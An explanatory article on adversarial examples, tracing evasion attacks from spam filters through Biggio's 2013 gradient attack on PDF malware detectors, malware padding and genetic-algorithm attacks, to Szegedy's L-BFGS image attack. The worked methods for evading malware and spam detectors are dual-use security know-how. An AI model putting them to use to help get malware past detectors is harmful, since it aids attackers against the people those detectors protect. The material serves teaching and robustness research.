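# Adversarial examples: the 2013 formulation and its spread from images to audio

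## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, though a person would judge the input unchanged or harmless. The input may be a photograph, a speech recording, an email or a program file. The alteration happens after the model is trained, unlike in poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training data. Adversarial examples are one form of what security researchers call an evasion attack, in which someone alters an input to get past a classifier.

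The earliest cases were spam emails. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues and then Lowd and Meek showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool simple spam filters while the message stayed readable (Biggio and Roli, *Wild Patterns*, 2017). In 2013, two groups independently found how to compute such changes with gradients, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). Battista Biggio's group worked on malware detectors, and Christian Szegedy's group, which worked on image classifiers, coined the term "adversarial example".

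### A spam filter worked by hand

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Many classifiers do this by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio, 2025), the slides of a talk at the RAID security conference, describes a spam filter simple enough to work through by hand. Each word has a weight, positive if it is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in an email, then classifies the email as spam if the total is above zero and lets it through if the total is below zero.

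The email is a stock tip that opens with "Start 2007 with a bang!". In the table, 1 means the word is present and 0 means it is absent.

| Word | Weight | Original email (x) | Change (δ) | Altered email (x + δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | +2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| bang | +1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| portfolio | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| winner | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| year | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| university | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
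| campus | −4 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **+6** | **−7** | **−1** |

The original email contains all five spam words and scores +6. The spammer misspells two of them, as "St4rt" and "b4ng". A human can still read them, but they match no entry in the filter, so the score drops to +3. Adding the word "campus" lowers it to −1, and the filter accepts the email. The change to the input x is called the perturbation, written δ, and the altered input is x + δ. Inputs that score exactly zero form the decision boundary between what the filter rejects and what it accepts, which the spammer needs the email to cross.

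Anyone who knows a linear classifier's weights can see which changes will affect the score most. Biggio and Roli note that the early attacks on spam filters worked this way, changing the words with the largest weights first so as to alter as few as possible. In a neural network, the effect of one pixel on the score depends on the other pixels, so attackers need the gradient to find the most effective changes.

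### Pictures, recordings and gradients

The email above is a list of seven numbers. A greyscale picture is a longer list, with one number for the brightness of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Many researchers test their attacks on 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, each of which is a list of 784 numbers. Colour pictures have three numbers per pixel. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) also treats a sound recording as a list, with 16,000 numbers per second, so five seconds of speech is 80,000 numbers. Each is a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767 that gives the height of the sound wave at that instant.

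The operation x + δ is the same for images and audio. The attacker adds each number in δ to the corresponding number in x. In a picture, this lightens some pixels and darkens others. In a recording, δ is a sound laid over the original. The only extra condition is that the result must stay within the permitted range, since a pixel cannot be brighter than pure white.

A classifier of photographs usually has more than two classes. It computes a score for each class and picks the one with the highest score, so the decision boundary between two classes is where their scores tie for highest. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) use a single number for this, the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. The classifier is wrong when this number is negative. If a photograph of a cat scores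 4.1 for cat, 3.2 for dog and 0.5 for fox, the number is 0.9.

A number of this kind is called a loss, and in an attack it is low when the model gives the output the attacker wants and high when it does not. Some authors instead keep the training loss, which measures the error on the true label, and have the attacker raise it, which is equivalent to lowering its negative. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), use this approach.

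The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list as long as the input. Each entry gives how fast the loss changes as the matching entry of the input rises. Suppose that a picture had just three pixels and that the gradient were (0.5, −2, 0). Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.005, and brightening the second by the same amount would lower it by about 0.02. The third would make no difference. An attacker would darken the first pixel slightly, brighten the second, compute the gradient afresh at the new picture, and carry on. (For the spam filter, the gradient of the score is just the list of weights.)

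Training also uses gradients, and Mądry and colleagues compare it with an attack. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss on given data, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input. The tools for training a model by gradient descent therefore include most of what is needed to attack it.

### Measuring a perturbation

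A norm condenses a perturbation into a single number for its size. Take δ = (3, −4, 0). The L1 norm adds up all the changes, ignoring their signs, and gives 3 + 4 + 0 = 7. The L2 norm is the straight-line length, √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, 4. All of them come from one formula,

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

with p = 1, p = 2 and p growing without limit. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also use L0, a plain count of the entries that changed, which here is 2.

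The choice of norm determines which perturbations count as small. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel digit by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an L∞ norm of 0.1, an L2 norm of 2.8 and an L1 norm of 78.4. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a norm of 1 in all three cases, so it is the larger change under L∞ but the smaller one under L2 and L1. Attacks under an L∞ or L2 limit therefore tend to change all the pixels slightly, while an L1 limit leads to large changes in a few pixels, which Biggio and Roli compare to salt and pepper.

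Papers on sound mostly use decibels, which express a ratio on a logarithmic scale. If r is the ratio between the amplitudes (heights) of two waves, it equals 20 · log₁₀(r) decibels. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the same decibel figure corresponds to a much smaller fraction of the power than of the amplitude.

| Decibels | Amplitude ratio | Power ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | about 1/2 | about 1/4 |
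| −20 | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| −30 | about 1/32 | 1/1,000 |
| −40 | 1/100 | 1/10,000 |

Carlini and Wagner compare the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the recording, which is the L∞ norm on a logarithmic scale. At −20 dB the peak of δ is one tenth of the peak of x, and a more negative figure means a quieter perturbation. Other researchers give the signal-to-noise ratio, which is 10 · log₁₀ of the recording's average power divided by the perturbation's average power. This ratio is based on L2 norms, and unlike with Carlini and Wagner's measure, a higher figure means a quieter perturbation. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the perturbation's root-mean-square amplitude is one tenth of the recording's.

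Peak and average measures of loudness can give very different results. For example, if every value in one second of steady buzz is either 1,000 or −1,000, a perturbation that changes a single value by 1,000 has the same peak as the buzz. It therefore measures 0 dB by Carlini and Wagner's method, as loud as the recording itself, though a listener might hear it as a click. The signal-to-noise ratio, which uses average power, is 42 dB, which would suggest a very quiet perturbation. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same measure.

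### Three ways to pose the problem

An attacker wants both a small perturbation and a low loss, but these goals conflict. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares more than 100 attack implementations, starts from this conflict. Lowering the loss produces more confident errors but larger perturbations, while shrinking the perturbation leaves the model only just wrong. Researchers have handled this trade-off in three ways. The spam filter can illustrate each, with its score as the loss and the number of changed words as the size of the perturbation.

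The minimum-norm formulation looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer:

minimise ‖δ‖, on condition that the model's answer for x + δ is wrong.

One word is not enough, because the largest weight is 4 and the score is 6, but two are. A spammer who left the spelling alone and added both "university" and "campus" would reach −1, the same score as on Biggio's slide, with one fewer change.

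The fixed-budget formulation, also known as maximum-confidence, sets a limit ε on the size and looks for the most confident error within it:

minimise L(x + δ), on condition that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

If the spammer can change at most three words, the best option is to add "university" and "campus" and misspell "start", which gives a score of −3. Biggio and colleagues posed the problem in this form in 2013 and solved it with projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the limit.

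The weighted sum drops the hard condition and puts both aims into one quantity:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · L(x + δ).

The constant c sets how much the loss counts relative to the size of the change. In the spam filter, changing a word is worthwhile when c times its weight (ignoring the sign) exceeds 1. At c = 0.3, only "campus" qualifies, and the email is still classified as spam, with a score of +2. At c = 0.4, "university" also qualifies, which gives the minimum-norm answer. At c = 0.6, "start" qualifies too, which gives the same result as a budget of three words. Raising c moves the attacker along the same trade-off between size and loss on which the other two formulations each pick a single point.

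For a neural network, nobody knows the right c in advance, and it differs from one input to the next. Carlini and Wagner explain that Szegedy and colleagues found their minimum-norm problem too hard to solve directly, so they solved the weighted sum for many values of c with an optimisation routine called L-BFGS. Pintor and colleagues object that tuning c for every input takes many steps. They search for the minimum norm through a series of fixed-budget searches instead, shrinking the budget when the current perturbation fools the model and enlarging it when it does not. The input moves back and forth across the decision boundary in ever smaller steps and ends up close to it. Neither method is certain to find the true minimum, because the loss of a neural network has many local minima and a gradient search can end in the wrong one, so the "smallest perturbation" reported in a paper is the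 smallest one found.

The formulations also lead to different ways of reporting success. For a fixed-budget attack, researchers report the share of inputs on which it succeeded at that ε, while for a minimum-norm attack they often report the median perturbation size, which is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that a real attacker would use the whole budget to make the error as confident as possible, so a security test should do the same. Pintor and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, later argued for minimum-norm attacks because testers who know the smallest working perturbation for each input can calculate the success rate at any budget without running the attack again. They are right about counting successes, but a slightly different model may well correctly classify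 an example that sits right on the decision boundary. A confident error is therefore safer for an attacker who cannot inspect the target.

### The attacker's aim and knowledge

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong output chosen by the attacker. The two are the same for the spam filter, which has only one possible wrong output for each message. With many classes, targeted attacks are harder, and some targets are harder than others, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one chosen at random. The distinction matters more for speech recognisers, which turn recorded speech into text. An untargeted attack on one may only cause a misspelling in the transcript, such as "sentense", which Carlini and Wagner point out is of little use. In the security literature, Biggio and Roli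 call attacks that aim at a chosen output "error-specific" and use "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs or users.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients exactly. Few outsiders have such access to a commercial system, but according to NIST, white-box attacks are still studied because they test a system against the worst adversary it could face. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries to the model or imitate it. Some systems return their confidence scores, so the attacker can estimate the gradient by altering the input slightly and comparing the scores. Others return only the final answer, and the attacker has to search for the decision boundary by trial and error. Even then, according to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

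The attacker can also train a surrogate model to imitate the target, use the surrogate's gradients to make adversarial examples, and try them on the target. Researchers say that an example transfers when it was made for one model but also fools another. In the many grey-box cases between white-box and black-box, the attacker has partial knowledge of the target, such as its architecture but not its parameters. Biggio and Roli doubt that a pure black box exists, since anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that it was trained on pictures of animals.

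### Whether a person would still give the same answer

The definition at the head of this section involves a person's judgement, and none of the formulas above contains one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, spell out how the person dropped out. Write f(x) for the model's answer and O(x) for the answer that people would give. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input x* that someone has constructed so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*). To apply this, a researcher would have to consult people about every candidate. The usual formal definition starts instead from an input x that the model classifies correctly, and requires two things of x*:

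1. f(x*) ≠ f(x): the model's answer changes.
2. ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε: the perturbation is small.

The norm-bounded definition agrees with the broad one only if O(x*) = O(x) for every perturbation within the limit. The small norm is a proxy for a person still giving the same answer.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that the substitution can fail. They turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They then altered digits within an L∞ limit of 0.4 and asked people to label the results. People switched their answer on 37% of the images altered by a program and on 88% of those the researchers had altered by hand. One of the models tested was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of the standard test images, not to change its answer under any perturbation within that limit. It agreed with people on only 12% of the images altered by hand, because it kept the old label when the digit had become a different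 one. But a limit of 0.4 is large, nearly half the distance from black to white. A common limit for colour photographs is 8/255, or about 0.03, and the assumption is much safer at that size.

A large norm doesn't always mean a visible change, either. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift of a picture is almost invisible to people but has a large norm, because it moves nearly every edge onto different pixels. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large changes deliberately. He altered small colour photographs until they turned into coloured noise, choosing the perturbation so that the model kept its original, correct answer. The model's accuracy stayed at 100%, while that of a second network, used as a stand-in for human viewers, fell to about 49%. The direct evidence on people is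 thin, since only five took part.

Each field uses its own criterion in place of human judgement. Spammers need the message to stay readable, and malware authors need the program to keep working. Audio researchers have moved from decibels to masking thresholds, the levels below which a louder sound nearby hides a quieter one. A measure that always matched human judgement probably can't be built. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had such a measure could classify any new picture perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled picture.

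## Malicious PDF files that pass as harmless: Biggio et al., 2013

Biggio's group developed its attack in response to a claim that nonlinear malware detectors are almost impossible to evade. Nearly a decade of work on spam filters had shown that linear classifiers are easy to evade.

### Spam filters before 2013

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with its own costs and gains. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words. Each word costs one unit and a delivered message earns 20, so the spammer adds at most 20 words. The filter was naive Bayes, a linear classifier that weights each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 afterwards.

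Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounts for the attack. It checks whether a spammer could have produced each incoming message by making the lowest-cost effective changes to a spam message, and if so, it raises the estimated probability of spam. This filter missed only 93 messages under attack, but its design relied on exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy. When the two sides took turns adapting, they fell into a cycle. The filter stopped treating the words the spammer was adding as signs of legitimate mail, the spammer switched to other words, and the filter began treating the first set as signs of legitimate mail again.

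A real spammer rarely knows the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied one who can only send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones it blocks. Their search starts from a legitimate email and removes its word differences from the spam message one at a time, keeping each edit if the filter still accepts the email. It also tries replacing two of the remaining differences with a single new one. Lowd and Meek proved that the final email has at most twice the minimum number of differences needed to pass the filter.

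They tried this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median attack changed between 10 and 34 words and took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and on the list of words the spammer could use. Naive Bayes required more than twice as many changes as the other filter, a maximum-entropy model. Both are linear, but the maximum-entropy model had more words with very large weights, so a few changes had a big effect. In 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the maximum-entropy model, the attack could not start because the search never found a single word that changed the filter's decision.

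### A detector that seemed to resist evasion

Neither group had tested nonlinear classifiers, and according to Biggio and Roli, the idea that these might be more robust was becoming popular. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) seemed to confirm it. A PDF file is a hierarchy of nested objects. The paper's detector ignores the content and records only which paths through the hierarchy occur in the file.

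The detector was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary where the margin between the two classes is widest. In a linear SVM, the score is a weighted sum, as in the spam filter. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the score depends on how close the file is to particular training files, which allows a curved boundary. The RBF version missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files and wrongly flagged ten of about 90,000 harmless ones.

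To test the detector against evasion, Šrndić and Laskov assumed that an attacker can add content to a malicious PDF but not remove any. They took the file that the detector most confidently rated as harmless and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious ones. The number of misses rose from 28 to 30. The paper gives this as a success rate of 0.025%, although two in 5,000 is 0.04%. The same attack worked far better against a linear SVM, but the paper reports that result in two ways. It gives a success rate of 50%, and elsewhere says that accuracy fell to about 50%, which on a test set that was half malicious would mean that nearly all the malicious files got through.

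Šrndić and Laskov had no rigorous explanation but suspected that the RBF kernel's nonlinear transformation was "mathematically hard to invert". They also suggested that models people can interpret are easier to evade. They advised against using decision trees for security because these models, which classify a file through a series of yes-or-no tests, were the easiest to interpret and trivial to evade.

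Their own ten-week trial on newly submitted files gave some reason for doubt. In one week, the detector missed 37% of the malicious files, mainly because 1,842 of them had exactly the same structure and fell just on the wrong side of the boundary. It caught a second group that differed only in having 11 additional paths. Šrndić and Laskov thought most of these files came from a single source that generated variants automatically. The missed files got past the detector without anyone having to invert the transformation.

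Biggio and Roli point out that copying features from a harmless file is an attack suited to linear classifiers, and that surviving a weak attack is little evidence that a classifier would survive a stronger one. An attacker could also use the gradient of the score to find which features to change without inverting anything, whether or not a person can interpret the model.

### The attacker and the objective

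Biggio's group worked with Šrndić and Laskov to test this idea in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), which begins by specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The detector gives each file x a score g(x), which is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. A file scoring just below zero would get through, but the defender could block it by moving the threshold slightly, so the attacker aims for the lowest score possible.

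An attacker with perfect knowledge has the trained model and can compute g directly. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the detector's features and classifier type, but doesn't have the trained model or its training data. This attacker collects similar files, trains a surrogate model on them and attacks the surrogate's score, ĝ(x). If the attacker can query the target, they label the collected files with its outputs instead of the true classes, since the surrogate should then reproduce the target's mistakes too.

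As for capability, the attacker can alter only the file under test, and only up to a limit d_max on its distance from the original file x⁰. How to measure distance depends on the application, and for spam it might be the number of changed words. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, a longer account of the same attack, note that malware authors have a reason to limit additions to a PDF: larger files take longer to transmit and so infect fewer machines. The attacker's problem is then

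minimise g(x), on condition that d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

with ĝ in place of g if knowledge is limited. This is the fixed-budget formulation, with d_max as the budget.

### Projected gradient descent

The algorithm that solves this problem is short:

1. Start at the original file, x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective at the current point and scale it to length 1.
3. Move a fixed distance t in the opposite direction, which lowers the objective.
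4. If the new point is more than d_max from x⁰, move it back to the edge of the allowed region.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a step lowers the objective by less than a small constant.

The fourth step is the projection. Suppose distance is measured by the L2 norm, the limit is 2 and the current perturbation is (3, −4, 0), which has length 5. Multiplying it by 2/5 gives (1.2, −1.6, 0), which has length 2 and the same direction. This step can also enforce other constraints, such as keeping each pixel between black and white. According to Biggio and Roli, researchers working on deep networks later reinvented this procedure independently.

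Some features, such as the number of times a keyword appears in a PDF, can only change in whole steps. For these, the attacker picks the feature with the largest gradient entry among those that are allowed to change in the desired direction, and changes it by one step. The attacker also checks that the change lowers the objective, because a whole step can overshoot the minimum.

### Gradients for three kinds of detector

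For a linear detector, g(x) = w · x + b, where b is a constant. The gradient is the list of weights w, as for the spam filter. This gradient is the same for every file, so the attacker keeps adding the same keyword until its count reaches the maximum, then moves on to the next best keyword.

The score of an SVM with an RBF kernel is

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b.

The sum runs over the training files xᵢ. The label yᵢ is +1 for malicious files and −1 for legitimate ones, αᵢ is the importance that training gave to the file, and γ controls how quickly its influence fades with distance. The gradient is

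∇g(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) (x − xᵢ).

A step against this gradient moves x towards nearby legitimate files and away from nearby malicious ones. The exponential gives distant files almost no weight, so the gradient nearly vanishes where no training file is close.

The neural network in the paper has a single layer of hidden neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and squashes it to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The output neuron does the same with the hidden neurons' values, so g(x) also lies between 0 and 1, and the boundary is at a threshold such as 0.5. Let sₖ be the value of hidden neuron k, vₖᵢ the weight from input i to that neuron, and wₖ the weight from that neuron to the output. The chain rule then gives entry i of the gradient:

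∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ sₖ(1 − sₖ) vₖᵢ.

### Mimicry

Gradient descent can lead the attacker into regions with little or no training data to constrain the detector's score. The score there is more or less arbitrary, and the search may stop while it is still positive. If the attacker is using a surrogate, ĝ and g may also differ in these regions, so a file that fools the surrogate may not fool the target.

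Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate files:

F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h).

This sum runs over n legitimate files only. The bandwidth h determines how close a file must be to x to have much effect, and λ sets the strength of the whole term. In the PDF experiment, λ was 500, h was 10 and n was at most 50. With n = 50, a legitimate file that differs from x by 10 keywords lowers F by about 3.7, while one that differs by 50 lowers it by less than 0.1. The term therefore moves the attacker towards the nearest legitimate files. This takes more changes than using the score alone, but is more likely to end in a region where the detector reliably classifies files as legitimate.

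Biggio and colleagues illustrated the difference with handwritten digits, using a linear SVM that separates 3s from 7s and an attacker with perfect knowledge. The attack took 500 steps, each changing the image by a total of 10 grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Without mimicry, the classifier soon classified a 3 as a 7, although even the final image only weakly resembled a 7. With mimicry, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. The steps add up to 5,000 grey levels, equivalent to switching about 20 pixels from black to white, which is roughly what Tramèr and colleagues later needed to turn a 3 into a 5. People might therefore no longer have read the image as a 3, but the paper reports no test of this.

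### The PDF experiment

The main experiment used 500 malicious PDF files from the public Contagio collection and 500 harmless ones from the web. Biggio and colleagues split them at random into 500 files for training and 500 for testing, and averaged the results over five such splits. The features were the counts, capped at 100, of about 100 keywords, which indicate what kinds of object a PDF contains.

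Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, because the format allows a new version to be appended to the old. The attacker could therefore only increase the keyword counts, and d_max, measured in added keywords, went up to 50. The attacker with limited knowledge trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by the target detector. For each detector, the researchers set the threshold so that 0.5% of harmless files raised a false alarm, then measured how many malicious files it missed. Each test set had about 250 harmless files, so 0.5% is one or two files, and small differences in the results mean little.

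| Detector | Following the score alone | With mimicry |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Misses almost every file after 5 to 10 added keywords | Misses fewer files |
| SVM with RBF kernel | Misses rise more slowly than for the linear SVM | Misses many more files if the attacker has perfect knowledge |
| Neural network | The search stalls on most files | Misses many more files, even with a surrogate |

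Without mimicry, attacks through the surrogate worked almost as well as attacks with perfect knowledge. Keeping the detector hidden therefore did little to protect its owner if the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier. But mimicry did not significantly improve attacks on the RBF detector when the attacker had only a surrogate, according to the 2014 account.

The attack on the linear SVM usually added the keyword /Linearized first, and often added /OpenAction, /Comment, /Root and /PageLayout. These keywords occur mainly in legitimate files, but an attacker can raise their counts by inserting comments, pages or harmless actions. Biggio and colleagues concluded that detecting malicious PDFs from their structure alone may not be feasible. They suggested training detectors to draw a tight boundary around legitimate files, so that an attacker would have to imitate one closely while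 keeping a working exploit. They expected this to cause more false alarms.

The RBF detector was harder to evade than the linear one, as Šrndić and Laskov had found, but it was still quite vulnerable. The 2013 experiment used different features from theirs, so it did not test their detector directly. Biggio and Roli report that Šrndić and Laskov then used the gradient attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

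### Flat regions and gradient masking

The neural network's apparent strength came from the factor g(1 − g) in its gradient. At the boundary, where g = 0.5, this factor is 0.25. For a file that the network confidently rates as malicious, with g = 0.999, it is about 0.001, or 250 times smaller. The factors sₖ(1 − sₖ) shrink in the same way when the hidden neurons' outputs are close to 0 or 1. The score is then almost flat around the file, and each fixed-length step of the algorithm lowers it so little that the search soon stops.

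Mimicry restarted the search because its gradient depends on the distance to legitimate files, not on the network. Evasive files already existed, but the score's gradient had not led to them. Researchers now call this gradient masking. The model has adversarial examples, but its gradients are useless to an attacker, so it looks safer than it is. A simpler remedy could also have worked here, which is to follow the gradient of the weighted sum that enters the final sigmoid. That sum ranks files in the same order as g, and its gradient does not contain the factor g(1 − g).

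The same problem recurred in defences for deep networks. In defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, a network learns from another network's output probabilities instead of from plain labels. It resisted gradient attacks at first. In 2017, Papernot and colleagues broke it by creating adversarial examples on a surrogate with a smoother score and using them against the distilled network. Biggio and Roli regard this as the limited-knowledge attack of 2013 in a new setting. Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence in 2017, with attacks that aimed for confident errors.

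In his 2025 slides, Biggio lists other reasons why gradient attacks fail, including errors in widely used attack software and defences that add randomness. A failed attack therefore does not prove that a model is safe. A model's accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on its true robustness, since a better attack may lower it. Mathematical guarantees provide a lower limit but are feasible only in simple cases.

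### Programs that must still run

A photograph remains valid after any small change to its pixels, but changing one byte of a program can stop it from working. Attacks on malware detectors therefore mostly add material that has no effect when the file runs, such as instructions that the program never reaches. Biggio and Roli note that these additions don't affect a detector that runs the program and observes its behaviour.

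Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013), in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, started from harmless files instead. Their method, reverse mimicry, hides malicious content in a legitimate PDF, whose structure already looks harmless. In tests with real files, it defeated several detectors that rely on structure. Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked PDFrate, a deployed detector, and found that even simple attacks substantially reduced its accuracy. The defence PDFrate's designers had proposed worked only against the exact attack they had anticipated.

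Grosse and colleagues published adversarial examples for malware detection in 2017, and researchers soon turned to detectors that read programs directly. MalConv is a neural network that takes the raw bytes of a Windows program as input, so nobody has to choose features such as keywords. Biggio and colleagues evaded it in 2018 by adding a few padding bytes, which the program never uses. Later versions of the attack extend or shift parts of the file to make room for new bytes elsewhere, and use the gradient to choose the bytes' values. The size of the perturbation is then the number of bytes added.

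Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2021) attacked detectors that reveal no gradient by using a genetic algorithm, which tests a population of candidates and generates new ones from the best. Each candidate was a selection of sections from harmless programs to insert into the malware. The attack evaded leading machine-learning detectors even with small insertions. It also evaded some of the commercial antivirus products on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many such products. Biggio describes the commercial result as surprising in his slides.

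Defences have had some success where the attacker's options are limited. Drebin, a detector for Android apps, is a linear SVM that uses features of an app's code. Demontis, Biggio and colleagues (2019) retrained it with a limit on the size of its weights. If no weight is larger than 1, each changed feature lowers the score by at most 1, so an app that scores 6 needs more than six changes to get through. If weights could be as large as 4, two changes might be enough. The defence makes use of a difference that Lowd and Meek had seen between their two spam filters.

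A 2025 study by Floris, Scano and colleagues applied similar methods to ModSecurity, a firewall that protects websites from SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a web request. Machine learning raised the firewall's detection rate from 60% to more than 95% with very few false alarms. A version designed to resist evasion raised robustness against adversarially altered attacks from 40% to more than 90%.

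## Photographs misread as ostriches: Szegedy et al., 2013

Unlike Biggio's group, which set out to break detectors that criminals already had a reason to attack, Christian Szegedy of Google and his six co-authors had no attacker in mind. They were examining two common assumptions about what deep networks learn from images, and they found adversarial examples while testing the second (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2014, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*).

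### Single units and random mixtures

A deep network passes an image through layers of units, each of which outputs a number called its activation. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers would collect the images that activate it most strongly and look for something they share. For one unit in AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012, these images showed white flowers, which suggested that the unit detects white flowers.

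Szegedy and colleagues repeated the exercise with random mixtures of units. The usual method ranks images by one entry of φ(x), the list of a layer's activations for image x. They instead ranked images by v · φ(x), a weighted sum of all the entries with random weights v. The top images seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. One mixture picked out white flowers and another dogs with brown heads. The group concluded that the meaning lies in a layer's activations together, and that single units have no special status.

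This depends on the researchers' own impression of what the images share. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon, the statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out that people are very good at finding themes, even in lists of random words. He asked how much meaning they would see in an equally large set of randomly chosen pictures. The 2013 paper doesn't include this comparison.

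The second assumption was smoothness, meaning that every image within some small distance of a correctly classified one gets the same label. Some researchers argued that deep networks can generalise even to images far from anything in the training data, such as a familiar object from a new angle, and they took smoothness for granted. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group looked for the smallest changes that would alter a network's classification, hoping to learn which features the network relied on. They expected to see changes to the background or the object's shape, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

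Ian Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, recalls in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that networks began to match people on several benchmark tasks in about 2013. Before then, mistakes were so common that errors like these would have attracted little notice.

### The L-BFGS attack

The paper writes r for the perturbation. Let x be an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, f(x) the label the network gives it, and l a different label chosen in advance. The problem is then

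minimise ‖r‖₂, on condition that f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r lies between 0 and 1.

This is the minimum-norm formulation for a targeted attack. The condition on the label is hard to work with, because the label stays the same over most small steps and gives the search no direction. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a loss that measures how far the network is from answering l:

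minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), on condition that every pixel of x + r lies between 0 and 1.

They solved this with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine. Plain gradient descent uses only the gradient at the current point. L-BFGS also stores the last few steps and gradients, and uses them to estimate how the slope is changing and choose the direction and length of the next step. The box constraint keeps every pixel within its permitted range. The group also trained its digit classifiers with L-BFGS. Biggio and colleagues had listed L-BFGS among the methods that could solve their problem, but chose gradient descent.

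The attack repeats this for many values of c. The paper describes the process as a search for the minimum c at which the network outputs l. The group cannot have meant this, because c multiplies the size of the perturbation, so a low c puts only a small penalty on large perturbations. In the spam filter from the first section, with the score as the loss and the number of changed words as the size, changing a word is worthwhile if the absolute value of its weight is greater than c.

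| c | Words changed | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | +6 | Blocked |
| 3.5 | 1 | +2 | Blocked |
| 2.5 | 2 | −1 | Accepted |
| 1.5 | 3 | −3 | Accepted |
| 0.5 | 7 | −7 | Accepted |

Any c below 3, however close to zero, gets the email through, so there is no minimum, and lowering c only adds unnecessary changes. The smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still works. "Minimum" would be correct if c multiplied the loss. Carlini and Wagner later described the method as finding whichever c gives the smallest distance, which avoids the problem.

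The procedure would find the exact answer for a convex loss, which has no false minima, but finds only an approximation for a neural network.

### Ostriches, cars and digits

Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, aiming to make it label them "ostrich". In the examples they published, which they say they chose strictly at random, AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The altered pictures look the same as the originals, so the paper magnifies the differences tenfold to make them visible.

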